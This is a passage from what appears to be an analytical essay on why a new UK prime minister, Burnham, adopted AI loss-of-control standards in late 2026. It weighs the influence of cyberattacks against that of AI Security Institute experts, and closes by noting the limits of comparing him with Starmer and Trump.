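The timing suggests that events were the stronger influence on Burnham. He told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen in importance since he took office. The attack on the work and pensions ministry had come the week before, and he said there had been more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. People outside the institute were also alarmed. In September Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister under Starmer, called for a new treaty on superintelligence after two Anthropic researchers warned that AI might kill everyone.

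But events cannot be the whole explanation, because Trump responded differently to many of the same ones. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. AISI's American counterpart received about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. The comparison gives only limited support to the idea that a government needs experts it trusts before incidents will change its policy. Trump also governs the country where the AI companies are based and sees himself in a race with China, and a better-funded institute might not have persuaded him.

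The content of Burnham's remarks is better evidence of the experts' influence than their timing. An attack on a ministry's computers naturally leads a prime minister to think about cyber defence, and Burnham did order a review of every department's defences, but it leads less naturally to AI systems that build their own successors. The institute's staff had been studying loss of control since 2024, and Burnham took his central conclusion from their letter and gave them the job of drafting the standards. If the government had let the institute decline, it would have had nobody ready to draft them.

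The order of events weakens this argument a little. Burnham had promised international standards in September, two months before the letter. His office published the letter on the afternoon of his appearance, alongside a cabinet committee and a G20 plan that must have taken some time to prepare, so it was probably part of a planned announcement rather than what changed his mind. Officials may have persuaded him in private earlier, but he could also have met the same ideas in Amodei's essays, or in the newspapers after the Anthropic researchers' warnings. Most plausibly, events determined when he acted, and the institute's staff had a good deal of influence on what he proposed.

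The result also fits parts of the recasting and politics accounts. None of the four guardrails is specifically about bias or unfair treatment, which fits the recasting account. But Burnham acted mainly to keep humans in control, and growth was secondary, which would be unexpected under that account. In support of the politics account, Narayan held the AI brief under both prime ministers, and he and the institute's scientists were there in both December 2025 and November 2026. The change must therefore have come from the new prime minister, the circumstances, or both.

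### Why this is a weak experiment

It is hard to make a clean comparison between the two prime ministers because the advisers and officials had also changed jobs. De Zoete and Ilott both had very different duties from the ones they had in the spring, and Leung had left Downing Street before Burnham spoke to MPs. The institute had moved closer to the prime minister.

The technology had also changed. In February 2026 Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research work, so de Zoete and Burnikell could not have written the same letter then. The strongest evidence appeared after Starmer left office.

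Four months is also a short time to judge a prime minister. By early December Burnham had spent more money on the institute, but the compact was still a year away and the standards were still drafts that companies could ignore. A better test would be whether he keeps safety at the top of the G20's agenda through a quieter year, with the same officials advising him but no attack on a ministry to make the issue urgent.
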